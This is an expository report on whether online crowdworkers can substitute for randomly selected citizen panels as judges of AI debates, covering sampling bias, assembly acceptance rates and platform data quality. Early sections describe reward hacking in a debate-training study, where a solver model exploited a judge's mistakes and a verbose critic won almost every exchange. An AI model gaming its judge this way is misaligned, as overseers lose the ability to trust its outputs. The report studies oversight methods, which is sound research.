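# Online Crowdworkers as Substitutes for Representative Citizen Judges of AI Debates

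## Citizen panels, crowdworkers and the job of judging an AI debate

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person, a group of people or another AI model. When the question depends on contested values, some proposals would use a panel of citizens chosen by lot, like a jury. Researchers who test debate rarely have such a panel and usually hire crowdworkers instead. These are people who do small paid tasks through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers sometimes ask the platform to match the group to census figures.

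### The debate procedure

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In the simplest form, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's win is the other's loss, training should push each to expose the other's mistakes.

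Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who heard only these answers would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and its opponent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to weigh the point on which the argument ends, not compare every destination. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues thought experiments should test.

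A judge's verdicts can be used to train the debating models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one copy of a model solve mathematics problems and another copy attack the solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and training then made well-rewarded behaviour more likely. This would be slow with human judges, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the human judge's decisions and using it to judge most debates. A fairly small set of human verdicts, including any mistaken ones, would then shape a very large number of automatic ones.

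People can also use a debate to check an answer before they rely on it. Experiments on this usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer.

### Why the judge matters more on questions of value

Researchers can score judges for accuracy when a debate is about a factual question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people on Prolific for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each debate set a true statement about science or technology against a false one, so random clicking would have produced accuracy near 50%.

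Researchers can also use an answer key to detect subtler problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained their solver without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct solutions fell. The solver had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking. Adding a critic reduced the problem, but critics could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues could measure the loss of accuracy because they had the correct answers and had kept them out of the debate training. They include value judgments among the tasks for which nobody has an answer key.

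*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay calling for experiments on human judges, points out that nobody can measure whether a debate reached the correct answer without an independent source of truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, where they staged debates on moral dilemmas before an AI judge and could not compute the judge's accuracy.

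Even with better measurement, two attentive people who follow every argument may still disagree about whether breaking a promise is worse than breaking the law. Replacing one with the other changes the verdict, though neither has made an error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the related objection that current oversight methods assume a single person can judge each subtask correctly, even though experts disagree on some of them. The answer to a value question depends partly on the mix of judges, and the verdict's authority has to come from who they were and how carefully they worked.

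A bad panel could go unnoticed. Suppose the public, after careful reading, would favour one answer by 60 to 40, and 30 of 100 hired judges do not read the debate. If those 30 click at random, the expected result is 57 to 43, a narrower margin but the same winner. If all 30 instead choose the less popular answer, perhaps because they consulted the same language model, the expected result is 42 to 58. Both results look like ordinary disagreement, and there is no answer key to check them against.

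Researchers can partly check judges' verdicts even on questions without known answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a debate about whether to interview a job applicant. Most people would agree that the decision should not depend on whether the applicant's name sounds black or white. Researchers can also screen judges, for instance by comparing their verdicts with those of people who had more time to think. However, the essay warns that a screen may bias the choice of judges, and that testing whether it works requires questions with known answers.

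A citizen panel might fill this gap. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as a possible remedy for people's tendency to accept arguments that suit their existing beliefs. Advocates of citizens' assemblies also favor random selection, but their arguments concern legitimacy as much as accuracy. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* calls for people selected by lottery to shape how AI develops, and *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are especially suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it. A majority of randomly chosen judges could still be wrong, and a vote would not reveal the error.

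### Two routes to a panel

Sortition means choosing a panel by lot from the whole population. In practice the lottery has two stages, with a round of volunteering between them. According to DemocracyNext, organisers first send between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to people picked at random from the most complete list available, such as a population or postal register. Involve, a British public participation charity, says organisers usually send 5,000 to 10,000 letters to random postcodes. Recipients who are willing to serve then register and give basic facts about themselves.

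The organisers then draw members at random from these volunteers, balancing the draw so that the group resembles the population in gender, age, location and some marker of social position, such as education or type of job. They sometimes balance opinions as well. The members of a 2017 assembly on Brexit, for example, had voted 48% remain and 52% leave, like the country. The chosen members then have to attend, and good practice is to pay them for their time and help with costs such as travel and childcare, which would otherwise keep some people away.

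A platform sample starts with people who find the platform and sign up. Prolific advertises a pool of more than 200,000 participants who have passed identity checks. Researchers decide who can see a study by choosing from several hundred filters, including first language, employment and approval rate, a measure of how a participant's earlier submissions fared. Researchers who want a sample that resembles the country choose the representative option instead, and Prolific divides the places among demographic groups. Anyone who lives in the country, is fluent in its language and belongs to a group with places left can then take part, mainly first come, first served.

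Prolific lets researchers block particular people from a representative sample or exclude those who took part in their earlier studies, but it allows no other filters. Carro and colleagues required English as a first language and an approval rate of 95% for their 2026 experiments, and the current rules would not allow those conditions on a representative sample. Someone hiring debate judges therefore has to choose between selecting for a good work record at the outset and matching the census.

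Survey researchers distinguish probability samples from opt-in panels. In a probability sample, every member of the population had a known, non-zero chance of being invited. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed themselves up to take surveys, so nobody can work out how likely any given person was to be in it. Baker, Blumberg and colleagues (2010) note in *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* that the name is slightly misleading, because every survey depends on people agreeing to take part. Writing for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, they advised against opt-in panels for estimating population values accurately, but accepted them for some other purposes. Doug Rivers of Stanford University, a member of their task force, disagreed with the conclusions and asked not to be listed as an author.

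By these definitions, sortition begins much like a probability sample but then loses some of the benefit of random selection. Most people who receive an invitation letter can ignore it, and those who reply may differ from those who do not. If willingness to take part is related to the opinion under study, the result is self-selection bias. The balanced draw can correct for the volunteers' ages or education, but it cannot include people who never replied. A citizen panel is therefore an imperfect standard too, although it starts with a random draw, whereas crowdworkers select themselves when they join a platform and again when they pick a study. Involve lists commercial survey panels as a possible source of assembly members, but cautions that people may see them as less reflective of the general public because panel members have already taken part in other exercises designed to extract their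 views.

### What Prolific's quotas match

A quota is a fixed number of places for a particular group. When researchers fill an opt-in sample until its shares of, say, age, sex and ethnicity equal those in the census, they have a quota-matched sample. The choice of variables differs between suppliers: Pew Research Center (2023) compared three opt-in samples whose quotas covered age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. Prolific offers representative samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States, with these options:

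| Option | Variables matched | Permitted sample size | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Age, sex, ethnicity | UK 300–5,000; US 300–4,500 | 50 |
| Political | Age, sex, political affiliation | UK 300–3,500; US 300–8,000 | UK 70; US 30 |
| Regional | Age, sex, region | UK 300–9,000; US 300–3,500 | UK 120; US 40 |
| Political and ethnicity | The political variables plus ethnicity | US only, 300–1,200 | Not stated |

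The size limits sometimes change. Prolific also labels the regional option "UK-only" in one place, although it publishes size limits for both countries.

The standard option divides people into 50 subgroups by age (18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54 and 55 or over), sex (two categories) and ethnicity (white, mixed, Asian, black and other). Prolific gives each subgroup one place and distributes the rest in proportion to the population. Because the top age bracket starts at 55, a sample can meet its quota of older people without including anybody over 70. No option matches education or socio-economic status, though Prolific hopes to add them. Organisers of citizens' assemblies routinely balance on one or the other.

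The match can also weaken during a study. If places remain open after 48 hours, the researcher can open them to people of any age. Prolific then reports an accuracy score based on the share of characteristics matched. In its example, 100 of 1,000 participants miss at least one of their three requirements, and the sample still scores 96%.

A good score of this kind is weak evidence that the judges' opinions are representative. Pew Research Center's *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* explains that once a supplier has forced a sample to match the population on some characteristic, the match is no longer evidence of the sample's quality. A Prolific sample has the right share of women because Prolific set that share in advance, and those women may still differ from other women in their views on the question under debate.

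### Who judges, and under what conditions

Citizen judges and crowdworkers differ in how organisers select them and what organisers ask them to do. Comparisons of the two groups often treat these differences as one.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a hypothetical British assembly on the risks of AI persuasion, with 100 members chosen by sortition. They meet for six full days and four evenings, a total of 60 hours, to hear from experts and interested parties and deliberate together. DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days in person, with skilled facilitators who make sure every member has a chance to speak. A crowdworker typically spends only minutes on the task, alone at a screen. The debates that Carro and colleagues used in 2026 allowed each side three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge had at most about 600 words to read. Judges do more in some designs. In *AI Debate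 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), they could question the debaters over three rounds and had to justify their final decision in writing.

Crowdworkers are appealing largely because they can supply many judgments. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* could not rule out that training an advanced system would take millions, or even tens of millions, of short human interactions. The imaginary British assembly has 6,000 person-hours. If its members spent all of that time judging debates, at 15 minutes each, they would produce 24,000 verdicts, but they would have no time for the learning and discussion they were convened for.

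The way judges are selected and the conditions they work under can vary independently. An organiser could write to people at random and ask them to judge one debate alone at home. Crowdworkers can also deliberate. Carro and colleagues had some of their Prolific participants discuss a debate in small groups with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. So if an assembly and a Prolific sample reached opposite verdicts on the same debate, an organiser could not tell from the disagreement alone whether different people or different conditions had caused it. Each problem also needs its own remedy. Better recruitment could reach people who never join survey platforms, but judges who had only ten minutes to think would still need longer sessions. If crowdworkers and a random sample agreed after answering alone, that would ease concerns about selection, but either group might still have reached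 a different conclusion after several days of evidence and discussion.

Even with the conditions held equal, a panel of crowdworkers could fail as a substitute in four ways. It may differ from the public in some way that affects the verdict and that no quota covers. Its members may pay too little attention, skimming the arguments or choosing a side without reading them. Long survey experience may have changed how they answer, especially among professional survey takers, who take surveys very often and mainly for the money. Finally, a language model's judgment may replace a person's, either because a participant had the model write or shape the answer or because an AI program completed the whole task.

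## Recruitment records: who joins, and what quotas can correct

The differences between a panel and the public start with who agrees to join. Organisers of citizens' assemblies know whom they invited and who accepted, so researchers can study both the people who came and those who stayed away. Survey platforms have no list of people who declined, because members sign up on their own. The same arithmetic describes the error from volunteering in both cases.

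### The arithmetic of volunteering

Let q be a person's probability of joining a panel when the chance arises, and let y be 1 if that person favours some policy and 0 otherwise. The average of y over the whole population is the true level of support. Volunteers are a skewed sample in which people appear in proportion to their q, so the support an organiser should expect among them is the average of q × y divided by the average of q. Subtracting the true level leaves the bias:

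bias = covariance(q, y) ÷ average(q)

The covariance is positive if supporters are more willing to join than opponents, negative if they are less willing, and zero if the two groups are equally willing. When it is zero, even a very low joining rate does not bias the estimate.

An invented example shows how large the bias can get. Suppose 30% of people follow politics closely and join at a rate of 9%, while the other 70% join at 1%. A proposed policy is favoured by 60% of the engaged group and 40% of the rest, so support in the population is 46%. An organiser who invites 60,000 people can expect 1,620 engaged volunteers and 420 others, an average joining rate of 3.4%. Of these 2,040 volunteers, 1,140 (about 56%) favour the policy, so most volunteers support a policy that most of the public opposes. The formula gives the same gap, where a covariance of 0.00336 divided by 0.034 is just under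 10 percentage points.

Sending ten times as many invitations would not change the gap. Neither would a payment that doubled both groups' joining rates, because the covariance and the average joining rate would both double. The gap narrows only if the less engaged group's rate rises proportionally more than the other's. If the less engaged joined at 3% instead of 1%, support among the volunteers would fall to about 51%.

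Quotas for age and sex would not change the result if political engagement were unrelated to both. About four-fifths of the volunteers in every age and sex group would be engaged and 56% would favour the policy, so any mixture of the groups would still give 56%. A quota on a trait correlated with engagement helps, though sometimes very little. If half of the engaged and a fifth of the rest have degrees, and a degree has no effect of its own on joining or on opinion, graduates would be 29% of the population and 44% of the volunteers. Reducing them to 29% of the panel would lower support only from 55.9% to 55.3%, because most of the non-graduates who volunteer are also politically engaged. A quota on engagement itself would remove the gap, but the organiser would have to know that engagement was the trait that mattered and how common it was in the population.

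### How many people accept

The joining rate in the example is close to what organisers of real lotteries see. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that, according to practitioners, typically only 2 to 5% of the people they contact are willing to serve. Its main case is Climate Assembly UK, which the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs such lotteries, organised in 2020. *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality* (Gill and Lord) gives figures for two smaller British lotteries run by the same foundation, for assemblies on UK democracy and on the arts in Coventry.

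Organisers of a 2019 German assembly on democracy planned for 3% of invitees to accept. They meant to take 5,333 addresses from municipal population registers, but some municipalities sent no data, and they invited 4,362 people (Bürgerrat Demokratie, *How sortition works*). Bürgerrat Demokratie's slides, *Losverfahren*, record 250 acceptances. The German parliament's 2023 assembly on nutrition had a higher acceptance rate, at just over one in ten of the 20,000 people invited (oekom, 2024).

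| Assembly | Invitations | Volunteers | Acceptance rate | Seats | Invitations per seat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK | 30,000 households (about 60,000 people) | 1,715 | 2.9% of people | 110 | 273 | Flanigan and colleagues |
| UK democracy | 20,000 addresses | 344 | 1.7% of addresses | 75 | 267 | Gill and Lord |
| Coventry arts | 15,000 addresses | 253 | 1.7% of addresses | 50 | 300 | Gill and Lord |
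| German democracy | 4,362 people | 250 | 5.7% | 160 (planned) | 27 | Bürgerrat Demokratie |
| German nutrition | 20,000 people | Just over 2,000 | Just over 10% | 160 | 125 | oekom |

Organisers count acceptance in different ways, so small differences between these rates mean little. Counted per household, the rate for Climate Assembly UK would be 5.7% instead of 2.9%. For the 2017 assembly on Brexit, 2,742 of 5,000 people expressed interest and 1,155 then agreed to enter the draw, so its organisers could have reported either 55% or 23%. The Brexit example comes from a wider review of acceptance rates in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025). The review found a median of 4% across 343 cases in a dataset compiled by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Nine in ten cases were below 11%, and only four cases were above 40%. About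 half the entries in the dataset have no rate, and Spada and Peixoto discarded one listed as 367%.

Shorter events often do better. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, collected rates from earlier studies that ran from 1% for two large American forums to 30% for the Australian Citizens' Parliament, with British citizens' juries and deliberative polls at around 20%. (A mini-public is any randomly selected group of citizens that meets to deliberate.)

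More people drop out after agreeing to attend. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* gives figures for Belgium's G1000, a one-day national event in 2011. Only 3% of those invited agreed to attend, and 70% of the people then selected turned up. A local successor, the G100, advertised random selection but recruited few of its participants that way. Its organisers telephoned 115 randomly chosen numbers, and Jacquet reports that three of those people came. The other 44 participants heard about the event from friends, family or advertisements.

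### Who stays away

Climate Assembly UK provides unusually direct evidence that people's refusal to take part can be related to their opinions. The organisers asked the 1,715 volunteers how concerned they were about climate change, and four were not at all concerned. A pool that mirrored the public would have included about 100 such people, so they volunteered at roughly a twenty-fifth of the average rate. Their proportional share of the 110 seats was about 6.5, so even seating all four would have left them underrepresented.

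Organisers rarely measure opinion this well and more often record education. In both of Gill and Lord's draws, people with higher qualifications were at least twice as common among the volunteers as in the population. The share of volunteers with the lowest qualifications was 0.31 times their share of the population in the democracy draw and about 0.4 times in the Coventry draw. In the democracy draw, the ratio for non-white people with the lowest qualifications was 0.16.

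The foundation had sometimes used the deprivation of a person's neighbourhood as a proxy for education. It already sends a fifth of its letters specifically to poorer areas, where fewer people reply, which brought the volunteers' addresses close to the national spread of deprivation. But more than half of the volunteers from the poorest three-tenths of areas had higher qualifications, almost the same profile as the whole pool. Gill and Lord contrast this with a figure of around 5% for the population of those areas, but that figure comes from ranking neighbourhoods by their average education, not from counting individuals, so it exaggerates the gap. The comparison with the whole pool is sounder, and it suggests that a quota on deprivation would have done little to correct the imbalance in education.

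A quota on education can fail if too few people with little schooling volunteer. The German democracy assembly aimed for 30% of members whose highest qualification came from a Hauptschule, the lowest of the traditional school tracks, and got 7%. University graduates took 35% of the places against a target of 18%. Sex was almost exactly on target and age was within a few points. With 250 volunteers for 160 planned seats, the organisers had few people to choose from, whereas Climate Assembly UK had more than fifteen volunteers for every seat.

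Education and age are easy to record, but they do not explain why people refuse. Jacquet interviewed people who had declined to join three Belgian mini-publics, each with an acceptance rate of about 3%. According to Equality by Lot's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), a blog post on the study, there were 34 interviews. Jacquet distinguished six reasons:

- a focus on private life;
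- a feeling of not being competent to take part;
- a dislike of public meetings;
- clashes of schedule;
- alienation from politics;
- a belief that the event would change nothing.

A sample of this size can show why people refuse, but not how common each reason is in the population. None of the three events paid participants, so some who refused might have taken part for a fee. But several of the reasons are attitudes that could affect a verdict. For example, someone who expects politics to ignore ordinary people may judge a debate about how far to trust an official body differently from others. Age and sex quotas would not bring that person in. Jacquet warned of "new deliberative elites", people who are selected by lottery but differ from everyone else in that they took the time to deliberate.

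In *Representative Personalities*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues measured one such hidden difference. Austria's statistics office sent 14,999 invitations to one-day assemblies, held in autumn 2023, on the lessons of the Covid-19 pandemic. Assembly participants answered questions on locus of control, which is how much people think their own actions, rather than luck or outside forces, determine what happens to them. They averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, while 2,603 people in a separate survey averaged 3.50. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations. Some of it may come from age, because the survey was designed for people aged 18 to 59 and the assemblies admitted people up to 89. The survey respondents had also chosen to take part, so the gap between assembly participants and the full population could be larger or smaller.

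Bechtold and colleagues also randomly varied the invitation letter, whose standard version asked for people's ideas and solutions. A version that stressed hearing different personal perspectives raised acceptance by about 17%, and the people it brought in had a somewhat lower sense of control, though they still differed clearly from the survey respondents. Better letters can therefore reduce a bias that no quota addresses, but the reduction here was modest.

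### Reweighting the draw

Flanigan and colleagues tried to undo self-selection at the last stage of a lottery, when organisers draw the panel from the volunteers. Their algorithm selects each volunteer with a probability proportional to 1/q, where q is that person's probability of volunteering. If one volunteer was nine times as likely to join as another, the less likely one gets nine times the chance of a seat.

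In the invented example, with 110 seats, each of the 1,620 engaged volunteers would have a 2% chance of being selected and each of the 420 others about 18%. The panel would have on average 33 engaged members and 77 others, the same 30:70 split as the population. Before deciding whether to reply, everyone invited would have had the same chance of ending up on the panel, about 1 in 545.

Nobody observes q, because organisers know the traits of those who volunteer but nothing about those who decline. Flanigan and colleagues therefore used 1,915 people from the 2016 European Social Survey as a comparison group. Statisticians call such a group "contaminated controls", because some of its members would have volunteered if asked. Still, if graduates are much more common among the volunteers than in the survey, they must join at a higher rate. The overall acceptance rate of 2.9% then helps to convert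 these relative rates into absolute ones.

Flanigan and colleagues used these comparisons to estimate each person's probability of joining, q. They modelled q as the product of a base probability shared by everybody and a separate probability for each recorded trait, which depends on the person's age group, education and so on. They chose the probabilities that made the observed data most likely. The estimated base probability was 8.8%, and the least willing volunteer had an estimated q of 0.78%. Education had the strongest effect, followed by age. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people joined at higher rates.

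With these estimates, the algorithm gave each group an expected number of seats within one of its proportional share, and no group on an actual panel was more than five seats from that share. Flanigan and colleagues also compared the algorithm with the Sortition Foundation's existing method on a simulated population of 60 million. The existing method gave some people less than half the chance they would have had in an equal lottery, while the new algorithm gave everyone a nearly equal chance. However, they built this population by copying the survey respondents and treated the estimated joining rates as true, so the simulation could test the algorithm only on the assumption that the model behind those rates was right.

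The method assumes that a person's chance of joining depends only on the traits that organisers recorded. In the invented example, an organiser who recorded only age and sex would estimate a joining rate of 3.4% for everybody, weight all the volunteers equally and get the same 56%. The estimate can be right only if any remaining differences in willingness are unrelated to opinion, and the Austrian results are a reason to doubt that. The method also assumes that everybody has some chance of joining. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that it can guarantee nothing to a person who would always refuse. They had to leave climate concern out of their main analysis because too few unconcerned people volunteered, and wrote that the organisers should have sent many more invitations.

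Most later work on selection has the narrower aim of being fair to the people who volunteered. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes algorithms that make volunteers' chances as equal as possible while still meeting the quotas. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains that the chances cannot be exactly equal, because reversing the skew of the pool means favouring volunteers from groups that rarely join. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) keeps chosen selection probabilities and makes the draw as random as they allow. These algorithms do not estimate how volunteers differ from people who did not volunteer, and *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) notes that the algorithms' guarantees hold only for the traits in the declared quotas.

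### The case against calling assemblies representative

Spada and Peixoto, who support citizens' assemblies, argue that advocates should stop defending them as representative of the public. They consider refusal one of the hardest problems because a bigger sample does not reduce it. In most recorded cases about nine in ten people decline, so members are drawn from what they call a new type of "usual suspects". Making service mandatory might not solve the problem either, as they cite research showing that American juries, which are mandatory, often lean towards white, older and more educated people.

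They also object that assemblies are small. The median assembly in the OECD dataset has 40 members. If 60% of the public favours a policy, 95 out of 100 random samples of 40 people will show support between 45% and 75%, even if nobody refuses to take part, and before any deliberation. The lists organisers draw names from can also miss people. Electoral registers, for instance, may leave out immigrants and homeless people.

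Their remaining objection is that once members have talked to one another, their opinions are no longer independent, and another group chosen in the same way might have reached a different conclusion. In this respect an assembly of 100 people is closer to one observation than to 100. To estimate what the public would decide after deliberating, organisers would have to run many assemblies in parallel and average their decisions, which Spada and Peixoto had never seen anyone do.

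Crowdworkers have an advantage in sample size and independence. A thousand people who each judge a debate alone give a margin of error of about three points, if we treat them as a random sample. Researchers can also weight their verdicts to correct for an excess of graduates, which would be hard to justify in an assembly where each member expects an equal vote. But a larger sample only narrows the margin of error and doesn't remove bias. In the invented example, a thousand volunteers would show 56% support, give or take three points, which would appear to rule out the true figure of 46%.

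Redman, Spada and Peixoto (2023) debated possible remedies in *How representative is it really*. Redman, who designs assemblies at the newDemocracy Foundation, pointed out that many assemblies require 80% support for a recommendation, so even a 30-point sampling error would leave half the public in favour. Spada and Peixoto replied that who is in the group affects how its members vote. If the people who stayed away had an argument that would have changed everyone's mind, the assembly may agree almost unanimously on the wrong option.

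Redman also recommended better pay and a more visible influence on policy, and cited Irish acceptance rates above 10%. Spada and Peixoto agreed that both changes could help, but later noted that the OECD data showed acceptance rates of 10% and 7.5% for two Irish assemblies. The rate was 3% for an assembly in Belgium, where assemblies are also established, and 44% in Georgia, which had almost no experience of them. Redman concluded that assemblies are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative", which leaves little of the original disagreement.

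A lottery still has advantages over a platform. Its letters reach people who would not think of signing up for survey work. It also makes a panel harder to capture, which is one of the reasons Spada and Peixoto prefer to give for using it. They recall an online town hall at which President Obama invited the public to submit and vote on questions. A campaign group mobilised its supporters, and seven of the ten most popular questions on the budget were about legalising marijuana. A company or campaign that wanted to sway verdicts on AI debates could ask its supporters to join a survey platform, but could do little to get them invited by lot.

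However, Spada and Peixoto know of only one study that compared random invitations with an open call for otherwise similar events, and it found little difference in who was included. The benefit of random invitations may depend on what organisers do after sending them. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)* examined a Lisbon assembly that did not balance its membership, and found that participants were more often white-collar workers and had more formal education. In contrast, Sack and Freier (2024) concluded in *Wissenschaftliche Evaluation Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“* that random selection and active management of participation had clearly made the German nutrition assembly more socially representative.

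That assembly was balanced on attitude to vegan and vegetarian food, which volunteers stated themselves, as well as on demographic traits. According to oekom, the selection used proportions of 88% meat eaters, 10% vegetarians and 2% vegans. *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* reports that an algorithm then put together 1,000 possible panels that met all the criteria, and the president of the parliament drew one. The Bundestag's *Random sampling* says that organisers write to so many people to reach groups that reply less often.

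Balancing a panel on an attitude close to the topic reduces the covariance in the formula more directly than balancing on age. Platforms can balance on attitudes, as Prolific does with its political option. This works only if a reliable survey shows how common the attitude is in the population and enough people with the rarer views volunteer. Debates about values may each divide people along different lines, so a panel balanced on attitudes to AI might still be unbalanced on religion or punishment.

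### Platform pools and the missing invitation list

Prolific advertises a pool of more than 200,000 people, compared with the 1,715 who volunteered for Climate Assembly UK. Even if every Prolific member lived in the United Kingdom, they would be only about one in 300 of a population of 60 million. About one in 35 of the people reached by Climate Assembly UK's letters volunteered. The two figures measure different things, because most people outside Prolific have never turned it down. Nobody knows how many considered joining and decided against it, so the platform has no acceptance rate, and the average q in the formula is unknown.

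The size of the pool is also a poor guide to how many members could end up in a particular study. To take part, someone must hear of the platform, sign up, be online while places remain and pick that study over others. Their q is the product of the chances at each step. Prolific's mostly first-come, first-served allocation favours members who check often. If a tenth of members looked for studies every day and the rest once a month, the daily visitors would make about three-quarters of all visits and might take a similar share of the places in a study that filled quickly. A platform's active pool can therefore be much smaller than its membership and over-represent frequent survey takers.

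Spada and Peixoto warn that samples from crowdsourcing services and social media advertisements suffer from digital divides (differences in people's access to the internet and ability to use it). The Sortition Foundation lets people respond to its letters by phone, so someone without a computer can still enter the draw. That person has no chance of joining an online platform, so their q is zero and no weighting can make up for it. Prolific's quotas also don't correct for education, which had the strongest effect on who volunteered for Climate Assembly UK.

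A researcher could borrow part of Flanigan and colleagues' method for a platform sample by comparing participants' education with that in a national survey, seeing which groups the platform over-represents, and weighting the verdicts accordingly. An invitation list makes other kinds of research possible. Because organisers had contacted identifiable people, Jacquet could interview those who refused. Bechtold and colleagues could test different letters on random groups, and the Sortition Foundation could see which areas were slow to reply and write to more people there. On a platform, the researcher can study only the people who joined, so the rest of the evidence has to come from comparing their attitudes with those of random samples.

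### The cost of a seat

According to Redman, a proposed Australian assembly on housing affordability would pay each member 3,000 Australian dollars for eight weekend meetings, or 375 dollars a meeting. This excludes the costs of recruitment, staff, venues and travel. Spada and Peixoto say that organisers sometimes spend tens of thousands of dollars on engaging participants. For an assembly of the median size, 40 members, spending 20,000 dollars on this would come to 500 dollars a member before the first meeting.

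Most of the gap in pay between an assembly member and a crowdworker comes from the length of the job. If the Australian meetings lasted seven hours each, a ten-minute debate judgment would cost about 9 dollars at the same hourly rate. Recruitment costs are harder to reduce, because the organizers of a lottery have to pay for letters to people who never answer. The British assemblies sent between 267 and 300 letters per seat. The German democracy assembly sent only 27, but it also had too few volunteers with little schooling to meet its education target. Saving on invitations leaves less room for the balancing meant to make the panel representative.

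Recruiting for a shorter task should take fewer letters per participant. Kübler and Rochat, in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, surveyed voters in three Swiss communities where any citizen may attend the local assembly and about 4 to 5% do. The cantonal government wrote to 9,000 randomly chosen voters, asking them to complete a questionnaire at home, online or on paper. The 2,710 valid replies amount to a response rate of 30%, or about three letters per participant. Men and the oldest age group were slightly over-represented.

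People may be less willing to judge an argument between two AI systems than to answer questions about their own town, and fewer may respond to a letter from a university than to one from the canton. At the Swiss rate, a researcher would need to send about 3,300 letters to recruit 1,000 randomly invited people to judge a single debate at home. At a 10% rate, the researcher would need 10,000 letters, still half as many as the Sortition Foundation sent to fill 75 seats.

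## Side-by-side surveys: representativeness and attention on different platforms

Platforms keep no record of people who never joined, but researchers can compare those who did with other samples by giving each group the same questionnaire at about the same time. Apart from chance, any difference in the answers then comes from who took part or how they went about answering.

### How the comparisons work

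To judge representativeness, researchers compare each sample with a benchmark, a figure from a source they trust more than the samples themselves. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, published in 2023, took its benchmarks from large government surveys and official records. Donald Trump, for example, won 47% of the vote in the 2020 presidential election, so a survey that put the figure at 42% had an error of five points. Pew ignored the direction of each error, averaged over the answer options of a question and then averaged over all the questions:

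average absolute error = mean over questions of (mean over answer options of |sample % − benchmark %|)

Benchmarks of this kind exist for facts, such as whether people smoke or voted, but no official record shows how the public would judge a moral dilemma. For attitudes, researchers have to compare their survey with another that recruited participants more carefully, and a gap between the two does not by itself show which one is wrong.

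Researchers measure attention by including questions with a known correct response. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) describe two common kinds in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*. One asks an ordinary question, such as which sport you like most, after a paragraph telling you to choose "other" and type a particular word. The other includes an absurd item in a long list, such as having had a fatal heart attack while watching television, to which anyone who is reading will answer "never". Researchers also look for people who finish implausibly fast and for straight-lining, giving the same answer to every question in a grid.

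### The trade-off between resemblance and care

*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro et al., 2026) is one of the broadest recent comparisons, with 13,053 participants. Stagnaro and colleagues ran the same survey on each platform between June 2022 and November 2023, using the platform's usual payment and quotas. Their benchmark was the 2020 American National Election Studies, an academic survey that recruits at random. For each sample, they added up the absolute deviations from this benchmark in both demographics and attitudes.

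They also built an index of response validity, which combined attention, effort, honesty, speeding and dropping out. The survey contained seven attention checks, a task that required effort and a question about the participant's own honesty. Prolific and Connect, a platform run by the company CloudResearch, each supplied two samples, one with demographic quotas and one without. Stagnaro and colleagues sorted the nine samples into three tiers:

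| Response validity | Samples |
|---|---|
| High | Prolific with quotas, Prolific without quotas, Connect with quotas, Connect without quotas, CRSTAL |
| Middle | Forthright, CloudResearch Toolkit (Mechanical Turk workers screened by CloudResearch) |
| Low | Lucid, Mechanical Turk used directly |

Lucid and Forthright came closest to the benchmark, but neither reached the top tier for validity. Both suppliers fill demographic quotas, and they also did better on attitudes that no quota covered. Prolific's participants answered carefully but resembled the population less. Every sample deviated more for Republicans than for other people and did worse on gun control in particular. Only Mechanical Turk, when used directly, did poorly on nearly every measure, and Stagnaro and colleagues advise against using it this way.

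Someone hiring debate judges would therefore have to give up some representativeness to get more careful reading, or the reverse. The kind of participants a supplier recruits to fill quotas is a more likely cause of lower-quality answers than the quotas themselves, because Prolific and Connect stayed in the top tier when they filled quotas.

Stagnaro and colleagues point to mobile phones as a possible reason for the differences in attention between platforms. About 70% of participants on Lucid and Forthright answered on a phone, compared with under 10% elsewhere. Peer and colleagues had earlier found that phone users also did worse within platforms. Across Prolific, Qualtrics and Dynata (the last two supply survey panels to researchers), computer users scored 0.43 standard deviations higher than phone users on a combined measure of attention, comprehension and honesty.

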